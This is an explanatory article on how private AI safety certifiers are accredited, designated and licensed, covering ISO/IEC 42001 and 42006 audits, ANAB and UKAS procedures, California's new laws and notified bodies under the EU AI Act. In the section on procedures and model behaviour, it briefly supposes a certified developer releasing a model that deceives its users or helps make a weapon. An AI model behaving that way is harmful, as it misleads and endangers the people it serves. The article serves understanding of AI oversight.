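# Accreditation and conformity assessment of private AI safety certification bodies

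## What certification, accreditation and licensing mean

In private AI safety certification, an outside firm or nonprofit assesses an AI system, or the company that builds it, and vouches for the result. This is a form of conformity assessment, which means showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. Boilers, lifts and medical devices have gone through conformity assessment for decades. An independent organisation that does this work and issues certificates is called a certification body, or certifier. Governments are now deciding which AI certifiers to recognise, and on what terms.

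Two events in September 2026 made the matter urgent in the United States. On 9 September Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed the first state laws on who may conduct AI audits, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On 29 September the White House released an accord under which large AI developers are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two developers could both meet its terms with reviews of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from a stricter rule, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

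### One certificate, followed upwards

In January 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it held a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 (Anthropic, 2025). This 2023 international standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work. To be certified, Anthropic needed such a system, with processes for finding and reducing risks, testing and monitoring, and informing users.

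The certifier was Schellman Compliance, which belongs to Desai's firm. In this kind of audit, the auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records to check whether the organisation follows its own procedures and whether those procedures meet the standard. They normally return every year for a shorter "surveillance" audit. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced an ISO 42001 certificate for four of its AI services. AWS reported that it completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

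Anthropic holds a management system certificate, which is evidence that the company's procedures meet the standard. The certificate does not establish whether any particular Claude model is safe, so it covers less than the phrase "for responsible AI" in Anthropic's headline suggests.

Accreditation is meant to give anyone relying on the certificate some reason to think that Schellman's auditors are competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies assess certifiers, and Schellman was accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American nonprofit. British law defines accreditation as formal recognition that an organisation is competent for a specific conformity assessment activity, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023). Accreditation for one activity therefore doesn't cover others. BSI, a large British certifier with long experience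 of accredited work, secured ANAB's accreditation for ISO 42001 only in March 2026, adding to those it already held for the same standard from the British and Dutch accreditation bodies (BSI, 2026).

Countries organise accreditation differently. Britain has a single accreditation body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which the government set up in 1995. The law requires it to be not-for-profit, and it gets most of its income from fees paid by the organisations it assesses. Officials meet it every quarter, ministers set its annual priorities, and the government can commission an outside review of its performance. Germany also has a single body, DAkkS, under the EU regulation on which the British rules are based. The United States has several competing bodies, including ANAB.

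Accreditation bodies in turn assess each other. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), a nonprofit society registered in New Zealand, began full operations on 1 January 2026. It replaced the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). Its first members included 156 accreditation bodies, according to ENAC, Spain's accreditation body. Evaluators from other accreditation bodies assess each member against the international standard for such bodies. Members that pass can join a mutual recognition arrangement, which lets a regulator in one country accept a certificate backed by accreditation in another. Regional groups run much of this work. UKAS's regional group is European co-operation for Accreditation.

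Anthropic's certificate dates from the time of the two older associations. The new organisation still recognises accreditations from that period, and ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* gives January 2029 as the earliest expected end date for the old marks.

No higher authority oversees the peer evaluators. Each level mostly checks the one directly below it, so the peer evaluators do not audit Schellman, and ANAB does not audit Anthropic. An accreditation body may observe a sample of a certifier's audits, but the chain does not require anyone to test a Claude model.

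### TÜV and BSI

The best-known certifiers are the TÜV companies and BSI. The TÜV companies are not standards bodies, though people often assume that both they and BSI are. TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD and their smaller namesakes grew out of the associations that inspected steam boilers in nineteenth-century Germany. They are now separate businesses that test, inspect and certify, and DAkkS accredits them for much of that work. Germany's national standards body is DIN. TÜV engineers sit on standards committees, as engineers from many companies do, but the TÜV companies do not issue national or international standards.

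The British Standards Institution (BSI) is Britain's national standards body, which publishes British Standards and represents the country in the international standards organisations. It also runs a commercial business in certification, product testing and training. An organisation that both writes standards and certifies could write the requirements to suit its own auditors, or give those auditors a head start.

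BSI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the government is the main barrier between its standards work and its commercial work. Under the agreement, BSI may spend government grants only on standards work and must keep that money entirely separate from its other finances. Its managers may not run the standards side in a way that favours the commercial side at the expense of people who use the standards. If the two sides collaborate, BSI must offer outside businesses a similar chance to collaborate, as far as competition law requires. British Standards may not discriminate between certifiers.

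BSI has further barriers on its commercial side. A separate company, BSI Assurance UK Ltd, holds accreditations for certification, and BSI's *Certification Business Policy* describes independent committees meant to protect its impartiality. BSI also declines to sell both consultancy and certification to the same client where the two might conflict. UKAS, which is independent of BSI, is one of the bodies that accredit its certification work.

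This protection is limited. The memorandum is not legally binding, and BSI (2024) acknowledges that its status as national standards body has no statutory backing. BSI also normally covers any losses on standards with profits from its other businesses, so the standards side has some stake in the commercial side's success even though their accounts are separate.

### What the certifier actually does

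A certificate is worth only as much as the examination behind it, and these examinations differ considerably. BSI now sells several of these examinations for AI. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three that BSI launched in October 2026.

Testing measures a characteristic by a set procedure. In BSI's performance assessment for large language models, testers run a finished application, such as a chatbot or a summarising tool, and measure characteristics like factual consistency and toxicity. The customer gets the results and a list of weaknesses.

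Inspection means examining a particular item and judging, partly from professional experience, whether it is in order. Lift inspections are a familiar example. AI has no established equivalent, though an auditor's review of one system's code, settings and logs comes close.

An audit compares an organisation's records and practice with a list of requirements. The work behind an ISO 42001 certificate is an audit.

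Certification is the decision and formal statement that follow, and it can be based on any of these examinations. BSI's ISO 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system. Its new AI Risk Management Assessment also leads to a certificate, which covers how well a developer controls the risks of a single product. Some schemes mix methods, such as AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction). Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, says it combines an auditor's review of code and logs with technical tests that include thousands of hostile prompts.

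In the AI field, a model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, including whether its safeguards hold. It differs from ordinary product testing in two ways that matter for certification. First, there is often no pass mark. Evaluators may report how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task without anyone having decided how much is too much. Second, the methods are unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that on 24 November 2026 the American AI safety institute asked for public comment on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. An accreditation body needs an agreed method before it can judge whether a laboratory applies that method properly.

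Politicians use these terms more loosely. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026), says American proposals for outside assessment cover people who "assess, evaluate, audit, or verify", and treats these as closely related activities. When a politician calls for AI "audits", readers therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether anyone will test a model.

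### Four forms of recognition

Accreditation is one way to identify acceptable certifiers. Governments have three others, and they differ in who decides, on what basis, and what happens to a certifier that lacks approval.

| Form | Who decides | On what basis | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An accreditation body such as UKAS, DAkkS or ANAB | An assessment of competence and impartiality for a stated scope of work | The certifier can usually still trade, but customers and regulators may refuse its certificates |
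| Licence | A government authority | Conditions in law, which the authority checks and can enforce by withdrawing the licence | The work is illegal |
| Designation | A government authority | Published criteria, which may include accreditation | Depends on the law: the certifier may lose only the official title, or may be unable to do legally required assessments |
| Registration | A government agency that keeps a list | Information that the firm files about itself | Depends on the law: the firm may lose only its place on the list, or may have to stop work |

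These forms of approval are often combined. The British government uses accreditation as the basis for appointing the bodies that carry out assessments under product law. Accreditation establishes that a certifier is technically competent, and appointment gives it its legal role. BSI's position under the EU's AI Act shows how important appointment can be. BSI has accreditation for AI management systems and has begun a pilot service for high-risk biometric systems, such as remote identification. It is still working towards designation as a notified body, the EU's term for a certifier chosen by a member state to carry out assessments required by product law. Until it is designated, its biometric service can only help customers prepare.

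California has adopted two of the forms in new laws. AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with a state agency. SB 813 creates a voluntary designation for "independent verification organizations". An executive order of 18 September 2026 brought forward some of the deadlines for putting the two laws into effect. To register under AB 1405, a firm files its contact details, a description of its services and procedures, and any accreditations it holds. Registration resembles a licence because firms cannot conduct covered audits without it, but they do not have to demonstrate competence to register. The law does impose rules on conflicts of interest. Neither law requires developers to buy an audit.

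Licensing by a federal AI office is still a proposal. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft from June 2026, includes provisions on independent verification.

Private companies also use the word "accredited", but with a different meaning. Sensiba describes itself as a fully accredited assessor for AIUC-1. The "accrediting body" is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the standard and runs its technical tests. The company watched Sensiba carry out an audit before giving full approval, much as a national accreditation body might. Unlike UKAS or ANAB, however, it was approving assessors for its own scheme.

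### What AI safety institutes do

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Britain founded its institute in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) summarises the institute's work as research, model evaluation and international coordination. The institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That fits the plan in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which was to first understand AI's capabilities and risks better, then use that understanding to inform regulation.

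The American institute, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change fits an executive order that renames AI "super intelligence" in government usage. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as writing guidelines, helping industry develop voluntary standards, evaluating American and foreign systems for national security risks, and representing the United States abroad. The centre also makes voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators. These agreements are the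 closest it comes to recognising certifiers, but signing one does not mean it has found an evaluator competent.

Neither institute accredits or licenses private certifiers as of December 2026. The same is likely true of institutes elsewhere, but this is less certain. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Kenya among the founders of an international network of institutes. It says such bodies generally aim to build governments' technical capacity to check frontier models, which is different from approving private firms.

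This would also be a lot for the American centre to take on. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit AI evaluators and fund their work, arguing that safety claims now rest on developers' own evaluations or on assessors they choose.

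### Five positions

There are five main positions on who should fill that gap. The first group would use the existing accreditation system, with UKAS, DAkkS and ANAB extending their work to AI safety and EU member states designating notified bodies under the AI Act. A second wants a government AI office to license certifiers and revoke the licences of those that fail. A third supports voluntary recognition, the approach of California and Singapore, in which government would publish criteria and endorse the certifiers that meet them, but certifiers could work without endorsement. A fourth thinks official recognition is premature until AI auditing has become a profession with its own training, qualifications and rules of conduct. The fifth doubts that private certifiers, whom developers choose and pay, should have this responsibility under any form of recognition, and would prefer to give it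 to public authorities.

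## The case for using the existing accreditation system

Accreditation bodies and the large certifiers argue that governments can recognise AI certifiers under existing rules. Kuch and Kirmes, who both work at DAkkS, argue in *AI Certification* that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place. They say the gaps are technical, because there is no agreed way yet to measure properties such as bias and robustness. A new licensing office would also lack agreed ways to measure these properties.

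A large part of the argument concerns trade. Members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to avoid making foreign firms repeat costly assessments, and mutual recognition between accreditation bodies helps them do this. A government that created its own licence for AI certifiers would have to persuade other governments to accept it.

The certifier BSI (2025) warned that the rush of firms advertising AI audits could create a "wild west" of unaccredited providers. BSI sells accredited audits, so it would gain if customers avoided unaccredited ones. Still, in most places anyone may sell an AI audit today, and customers have few ways besides accreditation to tell a competent auditor from an incompetent one.

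### Which standard fits which work

The rules are a family of standards, numbered from 17000, from two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. Each standard governs one kind of assessor. A face-recognition gate at an airport illustrates how the work is divided among assessors.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs certifiers of management systems. Their auditors would visit the gate's manufacturer and check how it runs its AI work, but would not measure how often the gate makes a mistake.

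ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to show that their methods suit their purpose, that their equipment is reliable and that they know how uncertain their results are. A laboratory could measure how often a biometric gate lets the wrong person through. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* reports that the French accreditation body, COFRAC, has accredited a laboratory for work of this kind.

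ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies and focuses on the inspectors' experience and their independence from the manufacturer. An inspector could examine the photographs used to train the gate and judge whether the people in them resemble the passengers who will use it.

ISO/IEC 17029 governs bodies that check clients' claims. These bodies establish whether a claim is true (verification) or, if it concerns a future use, whether it is plausible (validation). For example, a gate manufacturer might claim that its gate works equally well for passengers of all ages. A frontier developer's published claim that a model resists a certain kind of attack has the same form.

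ISO/IEC 17065 governs certifiers of products, processes and services. Each certificate covers the product, process or service itself. The certifier may draw on laboratory tests, inspections and audits. It works from a "scheme", a document that sets the requirements, the methods and the checks that follow certification. The certifier may not design, make or sell the products it certifies.

Peer evaluators assess accreditation bodies against ISO/IEC 17011. Under this standard, an accreditation body may not sell certification or consultancy, and the people who assess a certifier may not decide on its accreditation. The accreditation body must also reassess each certifier at least every five years.

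Kuch and Kirmes match the parts of an AI system to these standards as follows.

| What the assessor examines | Kind of assessment | Standard for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation that provides or uses the AI | Audit | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Dataset | Inspection or testing | ISO/IEC 17020 or 17025 |
| AI model | Inspection, validation or testing | ISO/IEC 17020, 17029 or 17025 |
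| Software and hardware | Inspection or testing | ISO/IEC 17020 or 17025 |
| The whole AI system | Product certification, with later monitoring | ISO/IEC 17065 |

In principle, then, the existing system can cover the model, but most of the AI accreditations that certifiers have announced since 2024 fall in the first row of the table.

### What a management system certifier has to show

NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, has applicants fill in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The form lists each clause of ISO/IEC 17021-1, and the applicant cites beside it the part of its own manual that meets the clause.

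Many of the clauses concern impartiality. A certifier may not offer management system consultancy or carry out internal audits for the clients it certifies. If a related firm has advised a client, the certifier usually waits two years before certifying that client's system. The same wait normally applies to an auditor who has worked for the client as a consultant. The standard allows the client to pay the certifier, but the certifier must examine its own income and show that commercial pressure does not affect its decisions. Whoever decides on a certificate must not have taken part in the audit.

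Other clauses set out the stages of an audit. In stage 1 the auditors study the client's documents and decide whether it is ready for stage 2, when they check whether the system works in practice. If they find a major failure, the certifier must verify within six months after the end of stage 2 that the client has corrected it, or else repeat stage 2. Surveillance audits follow in the first and second years, and a full recertification audit in the third.

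Some clauses in the standard show the limits of an audit. Auditors work from samples and must tell the client that this leaves some uncertainty. The client learns the auditors' names in advance and may object to their appointment. According to a note in the standard, the audit "is not a legal compliance audit", which matters to any government that hopes to use certificates as proof that a developer obeys the law.

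### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

Nothing in ISO/IEC 17021-1 is specific to AI, so a certifier could meet every clause with auditors who had only examined factories. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), usually known as ISO/IEC 42006, adds AI-specific requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. It was published in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, before the requirements for certifiers were final.

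Each auditor needs university-level education or professional training, 24 hours of relevant training, four years of full-time practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Before auditing an AI management system, an auditor must also have completed at least ten audit days or three full management system audits within the past five years, supervised by someone more experienced.

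The audit team as a whole must know the client's industry, the law that applies to its AI, and subjects such as machine learning, data quality, bias and impact assessment. If an AI system has seriously harmed people, the team must be able to trace the signs of the incident back to the relevant part of the management system.

A team leader needs further audit experience, supervised by someone who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people met that requirement in 2025, so until the end of 2027 a supervisor's audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, count instead.

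These requirements are sensible for auditing a bank that uses AI to detect fraud, but one year of AI experience is a low bar for auditing a frontier developer. The audit team must understand the client's technical field, which the certifier might define as natural language processing, and can bring in outside experts under an auditor's direction. But the standard's list of competences does not include designing or running model evaluations. An auditor can confirm that a developer tested a model for dangerous capabilities and recorded the results, yet be unable to judge whether the tests were good.

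Auditors' time is a large part of an audit's cost, so a certifier can undercut its rivals by sending fewer people for less time. ISO/IEC 42006 limits this by setting a method for calculating audit time. According to the contents list of the standard's final draft, the calculation uses the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, with factors that adjust the result. The certifier may divide the total among its auditors but may not reduce it.

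Audit time also depends on the client's role. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) tells certifiers to calculate it for AI producers, developers or providers, users, and organisations with several roles. Headcount is a poor guide to risk at a frontier developer, because a small team can build a model that millions of people use. Whether the audit time matches the risk therefore depends heavily on the adjustment factors.

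ISO/IEC 42006 bars a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The certifier may check whether a client is ready for an audit, but it may not recommend solutions. It may not conduct internal audits for clients, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". It also may not outsource any audits.

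The certifier also needs insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover, which could be a large sum if it audits a frontier developer. The cover is for damage that arises when an organisation fails to meet its obligations under ISO/IEC 42001. It is not product liability cover, so it is not meant to compensate people simply because a certified company's model harmed them.

Before the audit, the certifier asks which information the client will withhold, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit the system properly without that information, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. This gives the certifier some leverage, but the certifier also decides how much access is enough, and two certifiers could decide differently for the same client.

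An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must identify the version of the client's "statement of applicability", which defines the scope of certification. A customer therefore needs both documents to see what the auditors covered. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A certified developer may say that its management system is certified, but the certificate gives it no right to put a mark on a model.

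### From application to reassessment

ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) describes how a certifier gains accreditation in the United States. Other accreditation bodies follow a similar course.

A certifier seeking accreditation first sends evidence that it meets several of the main requirements in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and pays a nonrefundable fee. It then applies for a particular standard. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the requirements for AI applicants, including ISO/IEC 42006 and one of ANAB's own rules. ANAB checks that it has competent assessors for the job and invites public comments on the applicant for 30 days. In Britain, an applicant can first ask for an informal visit to find out how ready it is, according to UKAS's *Gain accreditation*.

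In the document review, an assessor compares the certifier's manuals and procedures with the requirements, as in the Indian form. ANAB expects the certifier to answer its questions within 30 days.

ANAB's assessors then examine the certifier's office operations, sometimes remotely. By this time the certifier, while still unaccredited, must have taken at least one client from application to a certification decision and a draft certificate. It must also have audited itself and reviewed the results.

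Next, in a witnessed audit, the assessors watch the certifier's team carry out all of both audit stages. ANAB sends as many assessors as there are auditors. A client may refuse to have its audit watched, but the certifier must then remove ANAB's symbol from that client's certificate or withdraw the certificate. If the client moves to another certifier, ANAB does not allow the new one to issue it an accredited certificate either.

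The certifier must address every failure the assessors found. A subcommittee with access to all the assessment reports then decides whether to accredit the certifier, and it may attach conditions. ANAB may drop an application that takes more than a year.

After first accrediting a certifier, ANAB returns to its offices within about six months and then normally every year. It also watches at least one of the certifier's audits a year for each standard, unless the rules for that standard differ, and ANAB's lead assessor chooses which audits to watch. Complaints, rapid growth or a conflict of interest can lead to more visits. If ANAB suspends the accreditation, the certifier may not issue new accredited certificates for the standard concerned. UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* also allows unannounced assessments.

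ANAB accreditation lasts at most five years, and ANAB repeats the full office assessment before it expires. UKAS's *Accreditation Process Infographic* (2022) shows a four-year cycle.

This is a demanding process for a new certifier, and much more thorough than the registration California will require. The checks are lighter after accreditation. If a certifier has a hundred AI clients, its accreditation body may watch one of those audits in a year and learn about the rest from files. The scope of an accreditation can also be very broad. NABCB has decided not to divide AI management systems into sectors, so a certifier whose witnessed client was a small software company gets the same accreditation as one whose client trains large models. The certifier must then make sure each new audit team has the right skills.

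### BSI and DEKRA

BSI and DEKRA, two large European certifiers, show how much accreditation for AI has progressed. DEKRA is a German company that began by inspecting vehicles and now tests and certifies many kinds of product.

| Certifier | Accreditation body | Scope | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI | RvA (Netherlands) | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | 9 December 2024 |
| DEKRA Certification, Inc. | ANAB (United States) | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | 4 November 2025 |
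| BSI | UKAS (Britain) | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | 17 November 2025 |
| BSI | ANAB (United States) | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | 10 March 2026 |
| DEKRA | RvA (Netherlands) | Three kinds of biometric AI system | 10 March 2026 |

BSI was first accredited to certify against ISO/IEC 42001 in the Netherlands. It announced the accreditation a month after certifying its first client under the standard, KPMG Australia (BSI, 2024). Certifiers commonly issue certificates before they are accredited, because they need clients on whom to practise auditing. Under ANAB's manual, a client certified before the witnessed audits normally gets the accreditation symbol only after it passes a further audit.

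British accreditation took longer. UKAS ran a pilot for which it set up a technical advisory committee, hired specialists, and observed audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. By September 2025, seven certifiers, including BSI, Schellman and TÜV UK, were close to finishing, and another 12 had applications under way. BSI was the first to pass. UKAS said the accreditation confirmed BSI's competence, impartiality and consistent approach. The pilot has since ended, and UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* invites applications through the ordinary process.

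DEKRA (2025) announced that its American company could now certify AI management systems, and in the same announcement offered customers "readiness and gap assessments". ISO/IEC 42006 allows DEKRA to tell a future certification client whether it is ready for an audit, but not to advise that client on how to close the gaps. It is unclear from the announcement whether the assessments include such advice, so an accreditation body would have to check the assessment reports.

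Other certifiers have since been accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. DNV has Dutch accreditation, LRQA has British accreditation, and DQS (2026) announced American accreditation in February. Japan runs its own scheme, according to isms.jp's *Accreditation of AIMS Certification Bodies*. The claim that accreditation already covers AI is therefore true for management systems.

The existing accreditation system works only partly across borders. BSI sought three accreditations for one standard, which it would have had little reason to do if mutual recognition did all that its supporters promise. BSI said the third, from ANAB, would give the American market confidence, which suggests that customers still look for a familiar national accreditor. ANAB also requires a certifier with foreign accreditation to go through its initial application process, though it may accept some of the foreign accreditor's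 assessments.

Accreditation can also be slow. ANAB's programme began in January 2024, only weeks after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*, which also reports enormous demand. But the first British accreditation came nearly two years after publication, and developers released several generations of models in that time. A management system standard can remain useful despite such a delay because it does not depend on any particular model, but the delay would be a much bigger problem for a standard for testing models.

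### Procedures and model behaviour

Critics of this approach point out that Anthropic's certificate does not cover what the company's models do. The text of ISO/IEC 42006 supports their criticism. In Stage 2 of the audit, auditors evaluate whether the client has implemented its management system and confirm that it follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. A developer could follow good procedures and still release a model that deceives its users or helps someone make a weapon, perhaps because the developer tested for the wrong thing or because no adequate test existed.

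Kuch and Kirmes accept much of this. They distinguish simple AI systems, whose rules an assessor can read, from "black-box" models such as deep neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to predict. Assessors can examine simple systems directly, but Kuch and Kirmes say they have to assess black-box models indirectly, through management systems and monitoring. They call the management system certificate the only "trust anchor" available for these models.

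One argument for using the existing system is that an organisation that cannot predict how its model will behave can still control the conditions in which the model works, by limiting inputs, checking outputs and watching for trouble. This is persuasive for a hospital that uses an AI system to read X-rays, because the hospital decides which images the system sees and a doctor can review each result. It is less persuasive for a frontier developer whose model takes requests from the public on almost any subject, because the developer can filter and monitor but controls far less of the setting.

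The better reply for supporters of accreditation is to extend the product and laboratory standards to models. This would need a certification scheme that sets requirements for a class of models, the tests to use, the results needed to pass and the checks to repeat after an update. Laboratories accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 would run the tests, and a certifier accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 would review the results and decide. The certifier could take account of an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which ISO/IEC 42006 expressly allows, to avoid auditing the same procedures twice. The accreditation body would watch the certifier at work. UAF, one such body, requires its assessors to witness at least one complete certification for each scope before first accrediting a product certifier.

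Accreditation can extend beyond management systems, as it already does for biometric AI. DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch accreditation body had accredited it to assess systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or categorise them by their physical traits or behaviour. BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* describes BSI as accredited for the same three kinds of system. Both accreditations relate to the EU's AI Act, but neither replaces designation as a notified body. DEKRA urged manufacturers to get certified before August 2026, when the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an EU amendment had postponed those duties for these systems to 2 December 2027.

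The biometric example supports the reply less than it seems to. BSI describes its work as evaluating technical documents, the manufacturer's quality management system and supporting evidence. Kuch and Kirmes similarly describe the procedure under the Act as an audit of the quality system and an inspection of the technical documentation. An assessor can therefore certify an AI product largely from the manufacturer's own records. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065 does not guarantee independent tests of a model, so anyone who wants them has to write them into the scheme.

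Biometrics is also an easier case than a general-purpose model. A face-recognition system has a narrow task, and its errors are fairly easy to define because it either matches the right person or does not. Kuch and Kirmes want the same clarity for other properties before laboratories certify them: an objective quantity to measure, a threshold that separates a pass from a fail, a test procedure that gives the same result in different laboratories and, possibly, reference datasets for checking the tests. They also warn that the tests developers use while building a system cannot simply be reused, because conformity assessment needs methods that work in a comparable way across many systems. Whether tests of frontier models can meet these conditions is a scientific question that accrediting more firms cannot answer.

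DAkkS is leading work on ISO/IEC 42007, a guide for organisations that design certification schemes for AI systems, and expects it to be published in late 2027. The guide will help them structure a scheme, but they will still need test methods and pass marks. Meanwhile, a government could require every firm that audits a frontier developer's procedures to hold accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006. That would supply the rules on competence and independence that Desai found missing from the White House accord, but would leave model testing to others.

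## The European Union's version: notified bodies under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives certifiers a legal power over developers that accreditation alone does not. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps doctors read scans. For some of these systems, a developer will need a notified body's certificate before selling them in the EU.

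### How a certifier becomes a notified body

Every member state must have at least one notifying authority, which assesses certifiers, designates the suitable ones and monitors them. A state may hand the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body, according to the European Commission's *Article 28*. The officials who assess a certifier may not decide on its notification, and the authority may not sell consultancy or compete with certifiers.

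A certifier applies to become a notified body in the state where it is established. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, sets out the procedure. The applicant describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it claims to understand. Accreditation is optional. An accredited applicant attaches its certificate, while an applicant without one must send documents proving that it meets every criterion in the Act.

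If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states, hence the term "notified body". They have two weeks to object if the certifier is accredited and two months if it is not. Accreditation also reduces the certifier's paperwork. If nobody objects, the certifier may start work. If somebody does, the Commission consults the member state and the certifier, then decides.

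Notification covers only specified types of AI system. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a list of codes that applicants must use. Some codes identify a use, such as emotion recognition, and others identify a technology, such as image processing or generative AI. A certifier could be notified for emotion recognition from video but not for systems built on generative models. Notification is much narrower than India's accreditation for AI management systems, which is not divided by sector.

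The notifying authority must investigate if it has good reason to think a notified body no longer meets the criteria or is neglecting its duties. It restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The notified body then has 10 days to tell its clients. The authority also reviews the certificates already issued and orders the notified body to suspend or withdraw any it should not have granted. After a full withdrawal, the other certificates can stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms there is no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for the systems.

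The Commission can investigate a notified body too. If it finds a failure and the member state does not act, the Commission may itself suspend or withdraw the designation. Private accreditation has no equivalent, because peer evaluators do not overrule accreditation bodies on individual certifiers.

### What the certifier must show

The European Commission's *Article 31* gives the criteria in full.

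| Subject | What Article 31 requires |
|---|---|
| Legal status | Legal personality under the law of a member state |
| Organisation | Suitable structure, quality management, resources, processes and cybersecurity |
| Independence | No ties to the developer, to its competitors or to any other operator with an economic interest in the system |
| Other activities | No direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and no consultancy that might conflict with the assessments |
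| Impartiality | Documented procedures that apply to the whole organisation |
| Confidentiality | Procedures that bind staff, committees, subsidiaries and subcontractors; staff may still disclose information to the notifying authority |
| Proportionality | Procedures that take account of the developer's size, sector and structure and the system's complexity |
| Insurance | Appropriate liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability or is directly responsible for the assessment |
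| Competence | Professional integrity, and enough permanently available technical, scientific, legal and administrative staff with experience of the relevant AI systems and data |
| Outside help | Enough expertise in-house to judge work that others do on its behalf |
| Coordination | Participation in the group of notified bodies, and up-to-date knowledge of standards |

The ban on using high-risk AI has an exception for systems that the certifier needs for its own operations.

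A notified body may subcontract work only if the client agrees and the subcontractor meets the same criteria as the notified body. The notified body must inform the notifying authority, take full responsibility for the work, and keep the records for five years after the subcontract ends. These rules are looser than ISO/IEC 42006, which forbids certifiers to outsource audits. They may suit AI better, since a notified body could hire a specialist laboratory to test a model.

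Article 31 of the AI Act sets vague criteria for competence. It requires "sufficient" staff with relevant experience, whereas ISO/IEC 42006 specifies years of experience and hours of training. Each notifying authority has to decide what is sufficient, and a lenient one could attract certifiers from the rest of the EU. The Act provides a way to narrow these differences through European standards for certifiers. Once the EU has formally recognised the relevant standards for this purpose, a certifier that meets them is presumed to meet the parts of Article 31 they cover.

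The rule on legal status means that a certifier from outside the EU, such as an American or British firm, needs an EU company unless its country has an agreement with the EU that allows its certifiers to do this work. Accreditation from ANAB in the US or UKAS in the UK isn't enough.

### Which developers may assess themselves

Most high-risk systems will never go to a notified body. Under Article 43 of the Act, whether a system must do so depends on its use and, for some systems, also on harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission may write "common specifications" with the same effect.

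The AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, along with education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and several others. For all the listed uses except biometrics, the developer assesses itself. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, then declares that the software complies. Following a harmonised standard would make the declaration easier to defend, but the company may assess itself with or without one.

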